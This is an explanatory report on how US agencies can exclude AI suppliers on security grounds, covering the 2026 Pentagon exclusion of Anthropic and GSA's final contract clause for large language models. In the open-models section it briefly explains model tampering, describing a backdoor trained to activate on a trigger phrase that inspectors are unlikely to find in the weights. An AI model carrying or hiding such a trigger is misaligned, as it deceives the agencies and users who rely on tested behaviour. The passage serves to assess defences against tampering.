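# Can Governments Exclude AI Suppliers on Cybersecurity Grounds? Security Requirements in Public Procurement

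## How a US agency can refuse an AI supplier

US federal agencies buy AI much as they buy other software. An agency publishes what it needs, companies make offers, and an official signs a contract with one or more of them. A handful of companies, known as frontier AI developers, train the most capable general-purpose models. If an agency doubts the security of one of these companies, US law offers several ways to refuse to buy from it, which differ greatly in how much the agency has to prove. They range from mild, where the agency writes a technical requirement that the company does not meet, to harsh, where Congress passes a law that shuts the company out.

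No company has a right to a federal contract, since the Supreme Court held in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) that the government, like a private buyer, may choose whom it deals with. But companies have a right to be considered, and most of the law in this area protects that narrower right. The distinction became pressing for AI suppliers in 2026, when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and two federal courts issued conflicting rulings on the exclusion.

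### The officials and their rules

The official who refuses a supplier is usually a contracting officer, who has legal authority to award, change and end contracts. Contracting officers work under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most executive-branch buying. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, including the Multiple Award Schedule, a standing catalogue of contracts open to all federal agencies. When GSA drops a supplier from the Schedule, the supplier can no longer sell through it to any agency. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, sets procurement policy and oversees information security at civilian agencies. The Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, has its own supplement to the FAR and some exclusion powers that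 civilian agencies lack.

Agencies make security demands because the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires them to. FISMA makes each agency head responsible for protecting the agency's information in proportion to the harm that a leak, an alteration or an outage would cause. The duty also covers systems that a contractor runs on the agency's behalf, so an agency cannot buy an AI service and leave security to the vendor. FISMA does not itself bar any supplier.

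These rules currently exist in two versions because the FAR is being completely rewritten. The FAR Council, which issues the regulation, began in 2025 with model class deviations, which let an agency change its own procurement rules for a whole class of contracts without waiting for formal rulemaking. Virtually all agencies adopted them, the law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). In June 2026, OMB (2026) announced the first of three releases of proposed rules that would make the changes permanent. The second came on September 18 and included Part 9, on contractor qualifications, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

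The provisions used to exclude suppliers have mostly kept their numbers. Standards for a fit contractor are still at 9.104-1 and debarment is still in Subpart 9.4, but security and supply chain prohibitions have moved from Part 4 to Part 40. The codified *Part 9* (2026) keeps a section 9.104-2 on "special standards", under which a contracting officer could set extra tests of fitness for a particular purchase. That section is empty in *FAR Overhaul*, the text that agencies now use, so an agency that wants a security threshold does better to write it into the contract requirements.

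### Three different security questions

"Is this supplier secure?" can mean at least three things, and an answer to one of them may be no help with the others.

An agency may be concerned about its own data: who can read what its staff type into the model, where the supplier stores it, and whether the supplier trains on it. It may instead be concerned about the supplier's defenses, and whether an intruder or a bribed employee could get into the supplier's networks and steal the model by copying its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Or it may want to know whether the model behaves as it did in testing, or whether someone has planted a hidden function in it.

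How well a developer protects its model weights does not determine how safe an agency's data is. A developer could guard its weights very well and still keep a copy of every prompt. If a cloud company hosts the model inside a government environment, thieves who steal the weights from the developer's offices would not necessarily get any government data, though they could study the weights for weaknesses.

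The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, GSA and the Pentagon authorized Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work through FedRAMP, the federal program that assesses cloud services. In March 2026, the Pentagon excluded the company anyway, on the ground that it might tamper with its models. Neither approval could resolve that concern, because the clearance covered the company's fitness to hold secrets and the authorization covered data protection. The relevant evidence was the testing that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers carry out on each new Claude model before anyone may use it.

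### Seven routes to a refusal

Two bodies in the table below hear bid protests, which are complaints by companies about the terms or outcome of a competition. They are the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an arm of Congress, and the Court of Federal Claims, which also handles money claims against the United States.

| Route | Who decides | What the agency must show | Notice to the supplier | Reach | Where to challenge it |
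|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security requirement | Contracting officer, with the office that needs the product | A real need for the restriction | The published solicitation | One purchase | The agency, GAO or the Court of Federal Claims |
| No authorization to operate | Senior official at the agency | Risk beyond what the official will accept | No fixed procedure | One system at one agency | Rarely open to direct challenge |
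| Finding of nonresponsibility | Contracting officer | Lack of a clear sign that the bidder is fit | Written grounds; earlier notice if integrity is in doubt | One contract | GAO or the Court of Federal Claims |
| Termination | Contracting officer | The government's interest, or a failure to perform | Written notice, often with time to cure a failure | One contract | A board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims |
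| Suspension or debarment | Suspending and debarring official | A listed cause, with evidence | 30 days to answer | Whole executive branch | Federal district court |
| Supply chain exclusion | Secretary of War or another authorized agency head | A risk of tampering, and no adequate milder measure | Depends on the statute | From one class of systems to the whole government | District court or the D.C. Circuit, depending on the statute |
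| Ban by statute | Congress | Nothing, beyond staying within the Constitution | None required | Whatever the statute covers | Federal courts, on constitutional grounds |

**Requirements.** A solicitation might require that the model run in an approved cloud, that the vendor never train on agency data, or that it report a breach within a set time. The contracting officer cannot award to an offer that fails a mandatory requirement, so the agency can exclude a supplier without accusing it of anything. Suppliers can read the terms in advance and protest them, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) accepts a protest against the visible terms of a solicitation only before the deadline for offers. GAO then has 100 days to decide. Its rulings are recommendations, but agencies nearly always follow them. The Court of Federal Claims also hears protests and can issue binding orders.

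A qualification requirement is a stricter variant, because a product must pass a test before its maker can win the contract. The agency must announce the test publicly and urge potential suppliers to take it. Under the *FAR Overhaul* text, the agency may re-examine a qualified product if the manufacturer has changed it enough to put the earlier result in doubt. The drafters had hardware in mind, but the rule fits AI fairly well, since developers replace their models every few months and a test of the old model reveals little about the new one.

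Under OMB policy, a senior official must grant an **authorization to operate**, formally accepting the risk of running an information system, before the agency uses it. If the official declines, staff may not use the product, even if the agency already has a contract for it. The decision applies only to one system in one setting, and the vendor can fix the gaps and try again. There is no regular appeal, though a company can protest a solicitation that makes authorization a condition of award.

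An agency can also use what looks like a technical refusal to carry out a ban on a named company. On February 28, 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied a request to authorize a Claude model. It was following the president's order, issued the day before, to stop using Anthropic's technology.

Before any award, the contracting officer must make a responsibility determination, which is a finding on whether the bidder is able and fit to perform. Without clear indication that it is, the officer must find the bidder nonresponsible. Section 9.104-1 lists the standards, which include adequate finances, a satisfactory performance record, integrity and business ethics, and the necessary "operational controls, and technical skills". Cybersecurity is not listed by name. An officer who thinks a bidder's networks are too weak for the job would have to rely on the controls and skills standard,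 and the bidder could answer that it is able to obtain what it lacks, which the same standard allows. If the bidder is a small business, the Small Business Administration can overrule a finding of nonresponsibility.

Agencies often buy AI through a reseller or a cloud company, which makes the developer a subcontractor. Normally the main contractor determines whether its subcontractors are qualified, but the contracting officer may do so directly when that is in the government's interest.

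A nonresponsibility finding covers one contract, but it can hurt the company's chances of winning others. If the finding rests on poor performance or integrity and the contract exceeds a set value, the contracting officer must enter it in a federal database within three working days. Other contracting officers consult this database before making larger awards. The entry generally becomes public after 14 days.

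The government can end most contracts for its own convenience, without alleging fault, if it pays for the work done and certain costs of stopping. A contractor can overturn such a termination only by showing something close to bad faith. The government can also terminate for default when a contractor has failed to perform. This is harsher, because the contractor may owe the extra cost of a replacement and carries the default on its record. The contractor disputes either kind of termination first with the contracting officer and then before a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. An agency can also let a contract lapse by not taking up the next option year. GSA ended its Schedule dealings with Anthropic far more abruptly, announcing the removal by press release on the evening of the president's order, according to the law firm Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain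 Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*.

**Suspension and debarment** temporarily bar a company from new federal contracts. Each agency's suspending and debarring official makes the decision, and the FAR forbids using either measure as punishment. The steps in the two processes come in a different order.

An agency official can suspend a company before hearing from it. The official needs "adequate evidence" of a listed cause and a reason why the government needs immediate protection, and the company then has 30 days to respond. To debar a company, the official sends it a notice of proposed debarment with reasons, and the company has 30 days to oppose it. If the company raises a genuine dispute about the facts, it may bring counsel and witnesses and confront the agency's witnesses. Unless there is a conviction or civil judgment, the agency must show that the cause for debarment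 more likely exists than not (a "preponderance of the evidence"). Debarment should generally last no more than three years.

The sequence protects the company less than it seems to, because the company is excluded as soon as an agency proposes to debar it. Wiley noted in *FAR Council Issues Long-Awaited Final Rule* (2025) that the Council declined to align this rule with the parallel rules for grants.

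Either measure binds the entire executive branch unless an agency head gives compelling reasons in writing for an exception. Existing contracts may continue, but agencies may not extend them or place new Schedule orders. Other contractors may not give the company a subcontract above $45,000 without a compelling reason. The subcontracting rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf items, which might well include an ordinary AI subscription.

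Debarment is poorly suited to security failures. The listed causes include fraud, bribery, false statements, unpaid taxes and serious breach of contract, but not weak cybersecurity. An official would have to rely on a willful or repeated failure to meet a contract's security terms, a false statement about security, or the catch-all for any other cause "so serious or compelling" that it affects the company's fitness. The official should also consider what the company has done to fix the problem, so a developer that has patched the vulnerability and disciplined those responsible has a reasonable argument against debarment.

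**Supply chain exclusion** is meant to stop someone from tampering with a product to spy on, disrupt or disable the system that uses it. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the Pentagon exclude a source from procurements for national security systems. The Secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must notify Congress. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) allows exclusion and removal of suppliers across government, and normally gives the source 30 days to respond. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) explains that Anthropic filed two lawsuits on the same day because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts.

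Congress can ban suppliers by statute more broadly than any agency can. Section 889 of the 2019 defense authorization act, the "Huawei ban", bars federal contractors from using certain Chinese telecommunications equipment even in work unrelated to the government. Venable found no precedent in procurement law for a ban that broad without explicit authority from Congress.

### Two limits on the power to refuse

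Competition law most constrains the milder ways of refusing a supplier. Under 41 U.S.C. 3306, an agency must write its specifications to permit full and open competition, and may include restrictive conditions only to the extent that its needs require them or a law authorizes them. A nearly identical provision applies to the Pentagon. A requirement can be lawful even if only one or two companies can meet it. When a bidder protests, GAO asks whether the agency's explanation of its need holds up under scrutiny, and it gives the agency more discretion where national defense or human safety is at stake. An agency that handles medical records should easily be able to justify barring the vendor's staff from reading prompts, but an agency probably could not justify requiring the highest grade of cloud approval for a tool that drafts public web pages. The limit on restrictive conditions hardly affects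 supply chain orders and statutory bans, because these are authorized by law.

The leading case on due process is *Old Dominion Dairy v. Secretary of Defense*, which the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit decided in 1980. The company depended on selling dairy products to American military bases overseas. After an audit alleged irregularities, contracting officers found the company nonresponsible for lack of integrity and rejected its bids without telling it of the charges. Each refusal formally concerned a single contract, but the government had effectively blacklisted the company. The court held that the Fifth Amendment entitled the company to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before it lost the work, though an informal exchange would have been enough.

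Lawyers call such blacklisting de facto debarment, because the agency shuts a company out as debarment would but without following the debarment procedure. In *TLT Construction* (2001), the Court of Federal Claims said a company can prove it by showing either that the agency stated it would award the company no more contracts, or that the agency's conduct demonstrates this. Proving it through conduct is much harder, since a company can lose several competitions in a row for a different legitimate reason each time.

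In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit applied the same reasoning to a security label. The Pentagon had listed Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, as a "Chinese military company", which damaged its reputation and made it ineligible for certain contracts. Courts look for this combination of damage to a company's reputation and loss of a legal entitlement, known as "stigma-plus". The D.C. Circuit counted the "right to be considered for government contracts in common with all other persons" as such an entitlement. Nine days later the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on *Hesai* in the Anthropic case. The court held that before attaching such a label, the government must notify the company, disclose the unclassified material it relies on and accept at least a written rebuttal, unless it can show a particular urgency. A general appeal to national security does not count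 as urgency.

### The same supplier, refused twice

Suppose a benefits agency wants a language model to summarize disability claims, which contain medical records. The solicitation requires the model to run in an authorized cloud and the vendor's staff to have no access to prompts. Northfield, an invented developer, offers its model only from its own servers, where employees review flagged conversations. The contracting officer rejects the offer.

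To defend that decision, the agency needs a few pages in the file that connect each condition to the medical records and to the agency's duties under FISMA. It does not have to show that anyone at Northfield misused a prompt. Northfield can license its model to an authorized cloud company and bid again next year, and the decision does not prevent other agencies from buying the original version.

The following year Northfield does that. Then a newspaper reports a break-in at its headquarters, and the agency head instructs all staff to buy nothing from Northfield, directly or through resellers. The instruction also covers the cloud-hosted version, which the burglars never accessed, and a small contract to translate public leaflets. Northfield can no longer become eligible again by changing its product.

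The agency now has to justify much more, because the instruction covers every purchase and the agency cannot point to the needs of a particular one. Competition law lets an agency head exclude a named source to keep alternative suppliers in business, but that power has nothing to do with distrust. Through the instruction, the agency also effectively says it will give the company no more contracts, which makes de facto debarment easy to prove. To keep the instruction, the agency must either follow the debarment procedure, which requires a recognized cause, proof and 30 days for Northfield to reply, or find a statute that authorizes the exclusion. A break-in is not a listed cause, and the theft of some office files does not show that anyone is likely to tamper with the model, which is the risk that the supply chain statutes address.

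The California court made the same distinction in the real dispute. It said the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" but that the broad measures against Anthropic were illegal. The benefits agency has a simpler remedy for its worry about the break-in. It can identify which of its contracts would suffer if a developer's network were compromised, write a network security requirement into those contracts, and hold every bidder to it.

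## The GSA contract clause for large language models

GSA chose the mildest of these routes, the contract requirement. In 2026 it put a set of terms for language models into a standard clause, GSAR 552.239-7001. (The GSAR is GSA's supplement to the FAR.) A developer that cannot accept the clause loses access to the many agencies that buy through GSA, but the clause does not bind an agency that signs its own contract with a developer.

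Most of the clause covers who owns government data, who may handle it and what they may do with it. The rest covers how the model behaves. None of its main terms requires a developer to protect its model weights, screen its staff or secure its research network, so a company could comply fully and still be easy to steal from.

### The policy behind the clause

The clause carries out instructions from the White House. OMB memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, directs agencies buying AI to maximize their use of AI developed and produced in the United States, and to bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public agency data without the agency's consent. A July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. OMB memorandum M-26-04,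 issued in December 2025, tells agencies to write those principles into their contracts.

GSA was supposed to be cutting its rules, so it needed these instructions to justify a long new clause. Koses (2026), GSA's senior procurement executive, explained in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* that agencies must minimize any regulation that lacks a basis in statute or executive order, is not essential to sound procurement, or departs from the overhauled FAR. The memo allows new language where an executive order or an OMB memorandum requires it.

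### Three texts in seven months

GSA published the first draft of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6, 2026, with a planned update to the Multiple Award Schedule. Contracting officers were to insert the nine-page clause in all solicitations and contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". Contractors had two weeks to comment. The law firm Sheppard Mullin objected in *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) that GSA had used the Schedule's own comment process, which is much quicker than ordinary rulemaking.

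GSA extended the deadline to April 3. In its notice to Schedule contractors, GSA (2026) promised to consider all relevant comments but said it would "not issue a formal response", so its answers to the objections have to be inferred mostly from what it changed. GSA also postponed the clause from Refresh 31, the Schedule update then in preparation, to Refresh 32, as the market research service GovWin IQ reported in *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). Refresh 32 came out on June 4 without the clause.

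The second draft appeared in the Federal Register on June 17 under a narrower title, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". This time GSA (2026) cited the complexity of the issue and asked for views before deciding whether to use a deviation or formal rulemaking. It held a listening session on July 14 and accepted comments until August 3, receiving more than 75.

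GSA chose the deviation and, on September 28, added its final text, effective October 19, to Koses's memo, RGO-2026-01. Under the memo's general terms, contracting officers may use a new deviation immediately and must use it from the effective date. The deviation stays in force until GSA rescinds it or makes it permanent through rulemaking, which would include another round of public comment. GSA has given no date for the rulemaking.

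| Term | March 6 draft | June 17 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that the government buys or the contractor uses to perform the contract | Language models that process government data, with exceptions | Language model products that the government buys and that handle its data |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Screening by risk, and a preference for developers incorporated in the US | Foreign-control terms remain, with relief for fully open models and open-source components |
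| Flow-down | Contractor answers for every "service provider" | Four sets of terms, one for each role in the supply chain | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Neutrality | Neutrality tests | "Unbiased AI principles" | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension of the model | For performance problems | Until the contractor fixes the problems | At any time |

### What GSA changed, and for whom

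The March draft would have covered AI that contractors used in their own work, as the law firm Jenner & Block noted in *AI for GSA Contractors*. A consulting firm that used a chatbot to draft a report for an agency would have had to ensure that the chatbot's developer complied with the clause. In June GSA limited the clause to language models that process government data. It exempted models that were only "incidental" to the purchase and models embedded in common commercial products. The law firm Jones Walker gave word processors and navigation tools as examples of such products.

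That left contractors unsure what the clause covered. The law firm Venable complained in *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) that GSA had defined neither "processed by" nor "incidental", and Holland & Knight (2026), another firm, expected companies to test how far the clause reached. GSA changed the trigger in the final text, so the clause applies only when the government is buying AI and the language model is a material feature of the product. The consulting firm now falls outside it, unless the agency gets access to the chatbot or the contracting officer decides otherwise.

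The final text is wider than the June draft in one respect. GSA now expressly includes document and productivity tools with built-in language models, so the clause may cover a word processor that the June draft did not. This is defensible if the concern is data, since a writing assistant in an office suite may process more sensitive text than a chatbot does.

*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), by Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins of Jenner & Block, notes that the June draft of the clause had a narrower trigger but extended beyond the Schedule to all GSA contracts. Koses's memo likewise covers all of GSA's contracting offices and purchases.

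**"American AI systems".** OMB had told agencies to favor American AI. GSA's first draft went further and prohibited "the use of foreign AI systems in the performance of GSA contracts" (quoted by Jenner & Block). The ban also covered any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled, so an American product could have failed to qualify because it used one open-source library from a foreign university.

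The draft defined American systems as those "developed and produced in the United States", without further explanation. Holland & Knight (2026) asked what "produced" could mean for a model built with global data, open-source components and foreign-born researchers. Unlike a car, a model has no final assembly plant. It may be trained in Texas by a team in London on text from around the world, and the draft gave contracting officers no way to decide where it was made.

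By June the ban had become a preference for developers incorporated in the United States, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The contractor also had to assess and reduce risks from foreign control. Incorporation is easy to check but reveals little about who owns a company or where its engineers work. The Professional Services Council (PSC), a trade association of federal contractors, welcomed the move toward screening by risk. PSC (2026) still objected to the flow-down duties for models whose weights anyone can download, because the contractor typically has no contract with the developer that could include the terms.

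**Government data.** Both drafts barred vendors from using government data to train their models. According to the procurement publisher PubKGroup, the June version also barred commercial use of the data and gave the government ownership of the data and of anything custom-built under the contract. GSA loosened the access rules in the final text, because a cloud service cannot run if only the prime contractor may handle the data. Hosting, technical support, security and maintenance companies may now have access, but "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. It would be hard to argue that training a future commercial model meets that condition.

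The records that a model generates as people use it posed a harder problem. Vendors need these logs to find faults and bill customers, but the logs can also reveal what an agency is working on. If staff at a trade agency tripled their questions about one foreign port within a week, a vendor that saw the pattern could guess that an investigation had begun, even though no single record was secret.

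The March draft let vendors keep technical data, such as token counts, only if it contained no government data or "government usage context", which GSA did not define. At the July listening session, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, proposed a three-part test: whether the information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could work that out even if no single record shows it. GSA's final definition is nearly the same. It covers records that exist because the government used the model and that, alone or together, reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, by K. Sophie Will (2026) for the news site FedScoop, reports that Tillipman was "obviously thrilled".

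Contractors also worried about losing their own property to the government. BSA, a trade association for business software companies, asked GSA to leave retrieval mechanisms and knowledge bases (the stores of documents that a product searches before the model answers) out of the clause. GSA did not do this, but it added proprietary content, reference materials and knowledge bases to the definition of "Background Data", the material that a contractor owned or developed independently of the contract. The definition of the model's outputs now also excludes that material.

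**Usage restrictions and precedence.** The March draft gave the government a license to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overrode any conflicting commercial terms. In *GSA's New AI Clause*, the law firm Baker Botts concluded that vendors' safety policies would no longer bind federal users. The draft also barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government*.

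The license wording was close to what the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic shortly before. Another law firm, Burr & Forman, set the two side by side in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*: the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", Anthropic would not agree, and the president told all agencies to stop using the company's technology. GSA published its draft a week after that order. The draft carries the date February 2026, though, so GSA may well have written much of it earlier. (GSA has since resumed business with the company, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported on October 28 that GSA had expanded its discount deal for Claude.)

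In June, GSA replaced the broad license with a narrower one but kept the precedence rule. The final clause overrides conflicting company policies, terms of service and click-through agreements, the law firm Wiley reports in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The narrower license conflicts with fewer of the restrictions a developer might place on its model's use, so the clause overrides fewer of them. A policy against using the model for surveillance would probably have been void under the March draft. It is much more likely to stand under the final text, though contractors and agencies could still disagree about a particular use.

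**Neutrality.** The June draft required models to follow the "unbiased AI principles" and banned developers from embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Microsoft, Nvidia and the data analytics company Palantir were among the companies that raised major objections to the draft. BSA wanted the duty limited to commercially reasonable efforts, with the agency that configures the model sharing some responsibility. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), another trade group, asked GSA to publish the benchmarks it would use and to give suppliers time to correct failures.

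The final text includes the efforts standard, which requires a contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Developers can at least describe what they did to meet that standard. GSA removed the ban on ideological judgments, but it could not drop the principles entirely while the executive order stands. A contractor must still supply related documentation and testing methods on request. GSA did not publish the benchmarks.

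BSA and Nvidia took opposite positions on flow-down. BSA, a trade group, asked GSA to limit the clause to companies that develop language models and to exempt most of those that only provide a service built on one. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model’s authorship," wrote Bruce Andrews, external affairs chief at Nvidia, which releases its own models, as quoted by Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

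The June draft had separate flow-down terms for developers, system operators, system integrators and service providers, but one company can easily fill several of these roles. GSA deleted the four definitions and adopted something close to Nvidia's principle. A "subcontractor" is now a firm that supplies goods or services in connection with the contract and also processes, transmits or handles government data.

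**Incident reporting.** The June draft gave contractors 72 hours to report an incident. The law firm Alston & Bird listed incident reporting as one of six groups of objections at the July session. Cloud companies already report incidents under FedRAMP, so a second duty with its own deadline can require them to report the same event twice. In the final text, the 72-hour deadline applies to a "material violation" of the clause. Deciding whether one has occurred is a legal judgment that a company in the middle of a breach may not be able to make quickly.

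### How the final clause works

The clause applies to a language model, chatbot, agentic system (one that carries out tasks with little supervision) or similar product if the model is a material feature and government data goes into it or comes out of it. Otherwise the clause is what Wiley calls "self-deleting", meaning that it has no effect even if it is left in the contract. The contracting officer therefore does not have to amend the contract to remove it, but the two sides can sign with different understandings of whether the clause applies.

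If the clause applies, the prime contractor must use "best efforts" to conduct due diligence on its AI subcontractors and oversee them. The June draft simply required due diligence, and lawyers could argue about which wording is stricter. The prime contractor then puts the clause into its contracts with subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model and handle government data. To prove compliance, it uses those contracts, attestations from the subcontractors and records of its own checks. It remains responsible to the government for all of this.

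Once the model is in use, the contractor has 72 hours to tell the contracting officer of a material violation of the clause. It has seven calendar days to report a "material change that materially increases" bias in the outputs, weakens safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, or makes the model less capable or less truthful.

The seven-day notice is the part of the clause that deals most directly with reliability. Developers update their models often, and an update can change how a model responds to dangerous requests even if the product's name stays the same. In March, GSA had tried to stop vendors' models from refusing requests on policy grounds. Now the contractor must report when the model's restraints get weaker. However, the supplier decides whether a change is material, and staff could use a weakened model for up to a week before the agency hears of it.

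The flow-down rule creates a further gap. Suppose a developer licenses its model to a cloud company, which runs the model on its own servers and sends no data back. The developer handles no government data, so on a natural reading it is not a subcontractor and has no obligations under the clause. The cloud company must still report any change that weakens the guardrails, but if the developer made the change, it may be the only one that knows. A careful cloud company would have to negotiate a right to be told about such changes.

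Besides relying on notices, the government may run automated assessments of the model. These can measure how biased, truthful and safe it is, look for "unsolicited ideological content", and cover anything else the government chooses. That open-ended last item lets GSA add tests later without amending the contract. The government may also "suspend use of the LLM at any time". This is worse for suppliers than the June version, under which suspension would last "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". That wording implied both a reason for the suspension and a way to end it.

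If the government terminates the contract for cause, the contractor may have to pay for decommissioning the model (taking it out of service). The final clause caps this liability at 25% of the value of the affected task or delivery order, which is an individual purchase under a larger contract. On a $2 million order, the contractor would owe at most $500,000. The cap makes the risk easier to insure and matters most to small resellers, which might otherwise owe more than they earned.

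### Open models

GSA sorts openly available AI into three groups, and the differences matter most for foreign products. A *fully open model* has public architecture, parameters, code and datasets, including those for training, validation and testing. An *open-weight model* has public parameters, but its training code and data are not public. An *open-LLM component* is free and open-source software that anyone may use, study, modify and redistribute.

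A prime contractor does not have to pass on the terms about origin, ownership, jurisdiction or foreign control for fully open models and open-source components. This exemption does not cover models that are only open-weight. Few well-known models qualify as fully open, because developers rarely publish their training data. One exception is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle.

This distinction makes little sense as a way to protect government data, because an agency's contractor can download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers without sending the foreign developer anything. The distinction is easier to defend as a precaution against tampering. Someone training a model can teach it to behave differently when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and inspectors are unlikely to find this by looking at the weights. They have a better chance with the training data and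 code, although few contractors could afford to search trillions of words thoroughly.

The rule also fits awkwardly with the new definition of a subcontractor. A foreign laboratory that posts its weights online and never touches government data would not seem to be a subcontractor, so the contractor would have nobody to pass the terms to. The missing exception may then mean only that the prime contractor itself is responsible for the model's foreign origin. This at best partly answers PSC's objection that nobody can pass terms down to a stranger who has posted a file.

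### The supplier's own security

Some of the clause's duties apply to a supplier's networks. A developer that runs its model for an agency on its own computers must protect the government data on them, and a break-in that exposed the data would probably be a material violation. This duty covers only government data. If thieves copied the weights from a research cluster that held no agency records, none of the main duties would clearly require the developer to report it. GSA could ask about such a theft during its own checks, but the clause does not require developers to protect weights well as a condition of sale.

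Part 540 of GSA's acquisition regulation, which is separate from the language model clause, deals with security risks in what the agency buys. *Upcoming RGO Acquisition Changes* (2026), a GSA flyer, lists "compliance, legal or cybersecurity" risks alongside foreign ownership and geopolitical threats. If such a risk cannot be mitigated, contracting officers may remove specific products, decline to extend a contract, cancel it or terminate it. These powers are not specific to AI, but an officer who thought a developer's defenses were dangerously weak would have a better argument for acting under Part 540 than under the language model clause.

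### How a supplier could be shut out

To illustrate the March draft, Baker Botts described a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs through its Schedule contract. The tool depends on a large developer's model, which the company uses under a click-through agreement it cannot negotiate. The final clause would still cover the tool if the model is a material feature, because the tool reads the department's documents.

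The developer might refuse the terms. The small company would then have to use another model to perform its contract, as would every other reseller that sends the developer government data. No official would have made a finding against the developer, so it would have nothing to appeal. The developer could keep some of the market by licensing its model to a cloud company that handles the data itself.

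*Due diligence* could also end the sale. The small company might find that the developer stores prompts for longer than the clause allows or will not sign an attestation. The contracting officer might also decide that the company's records of its checks are inadequate. Because the company is responsible for the developer's mistakes, it has reason to drop a supplier over a mere doubt. A developer that loses business this way has little recourse, since GAO does not normally hear complaints about a contractor's choice of subcontractor.

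*Suspension of the model* is the quickest method. The department could tell its staff to stop using the tool the same day, without waiting for a test result or giving the developer a chance to reply. Unlike the formal suspension of a company, this leaves the developer eligible for other work. But where the agency pays by usage, the supplier earns nothing while the model is off, and the clause sets no deadline for the agency to decide.

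The power to suspend a product is useful in a real emergency, such as when a model starts revealing one veteran's records to another. But if agencies suspended every product from one developer on the same day for reasons unrelated to any contract, the developer could plausibly claim de facto debarment.

*Termination for cause* does the most lasting damage. In June GSA added written notice and a chance to correct the problem before termination, as contractors had asked. A contractor that still fails loses the work, may owe the decommissioning costs and has to explain the termination when it bids again. Under GSA's rules, if a contracting officer later finds the company nonresponsible for a reason other than capacity or finances, the officer must send a copy of that finding to the agency's suspension and debarment official. Under the same rules, officers should avoid repeated findings based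 on the same past performance, "due to the potential for de facto debarment".

### Contracts already in force

The final clause applies to contracts that GSA has already signed only if a contracting officer chooses to add it. GSA's rules then require "appropriate consideration", meaning that the contractor must get something in return. For the thousands of contracts on the Schedule, GSA uses a mass modification, which offers every contractor the same amendment.

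GSA planned to include the clause in Refresh 34, scheduled for November 6, 2026, after a webinar on October 26. Each existing contract would get the clause only when the contractor accepted the modification. Contractors had 60 days to accept Refresh 31. The same period for Refresh 34 would end about January 5, 2027, so many Schedule contracts could still lack the clause in early December even if GSA kept to its plan. GSA had already held the clause back from two earlier refreshes.

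An existing contractor can decline the modification without breaching its contract. But Schedule contracts run in five-year periods, and GSA can decline to renew one. A company that sells many products but only one AI tool would probably do better to withdraw the tool than to risk its whole contract.

### The objections that remain

Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule, but GSA did not. Most of the other critics got part of what they wanted. An agency spokesperson said GSA had revised the text to "reduce duplicative compliance burdens, clarify definitions and contractor obligations, and improve commercial workability". The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, acknowledged many improvements but said several areas "could hamper technology companies" that want to sell to the government.

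Civil liberties groups are more worried about how officials will use the tests. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supports testing models for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She fears that an agency could label some content ideological and refuse to work with the company because of it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks even the milder wording on objectivity leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to pressure a vendor, though he considers the final text much less open to political abuse than the drafts.

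Their concern is stronger when the testing and suspension terms are read together. An agency may choose a test it has not announced, decide for itself what the result means and turn the model off. In the coming rulemaking, GSA could reduce the risk without giving up the emergency power by publishing the tests, as the Association for Competitive Technology proposed, and requiring a written reason within a few days of any suspension.

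## FedRAMP: security approval before an agency may use a cloud service

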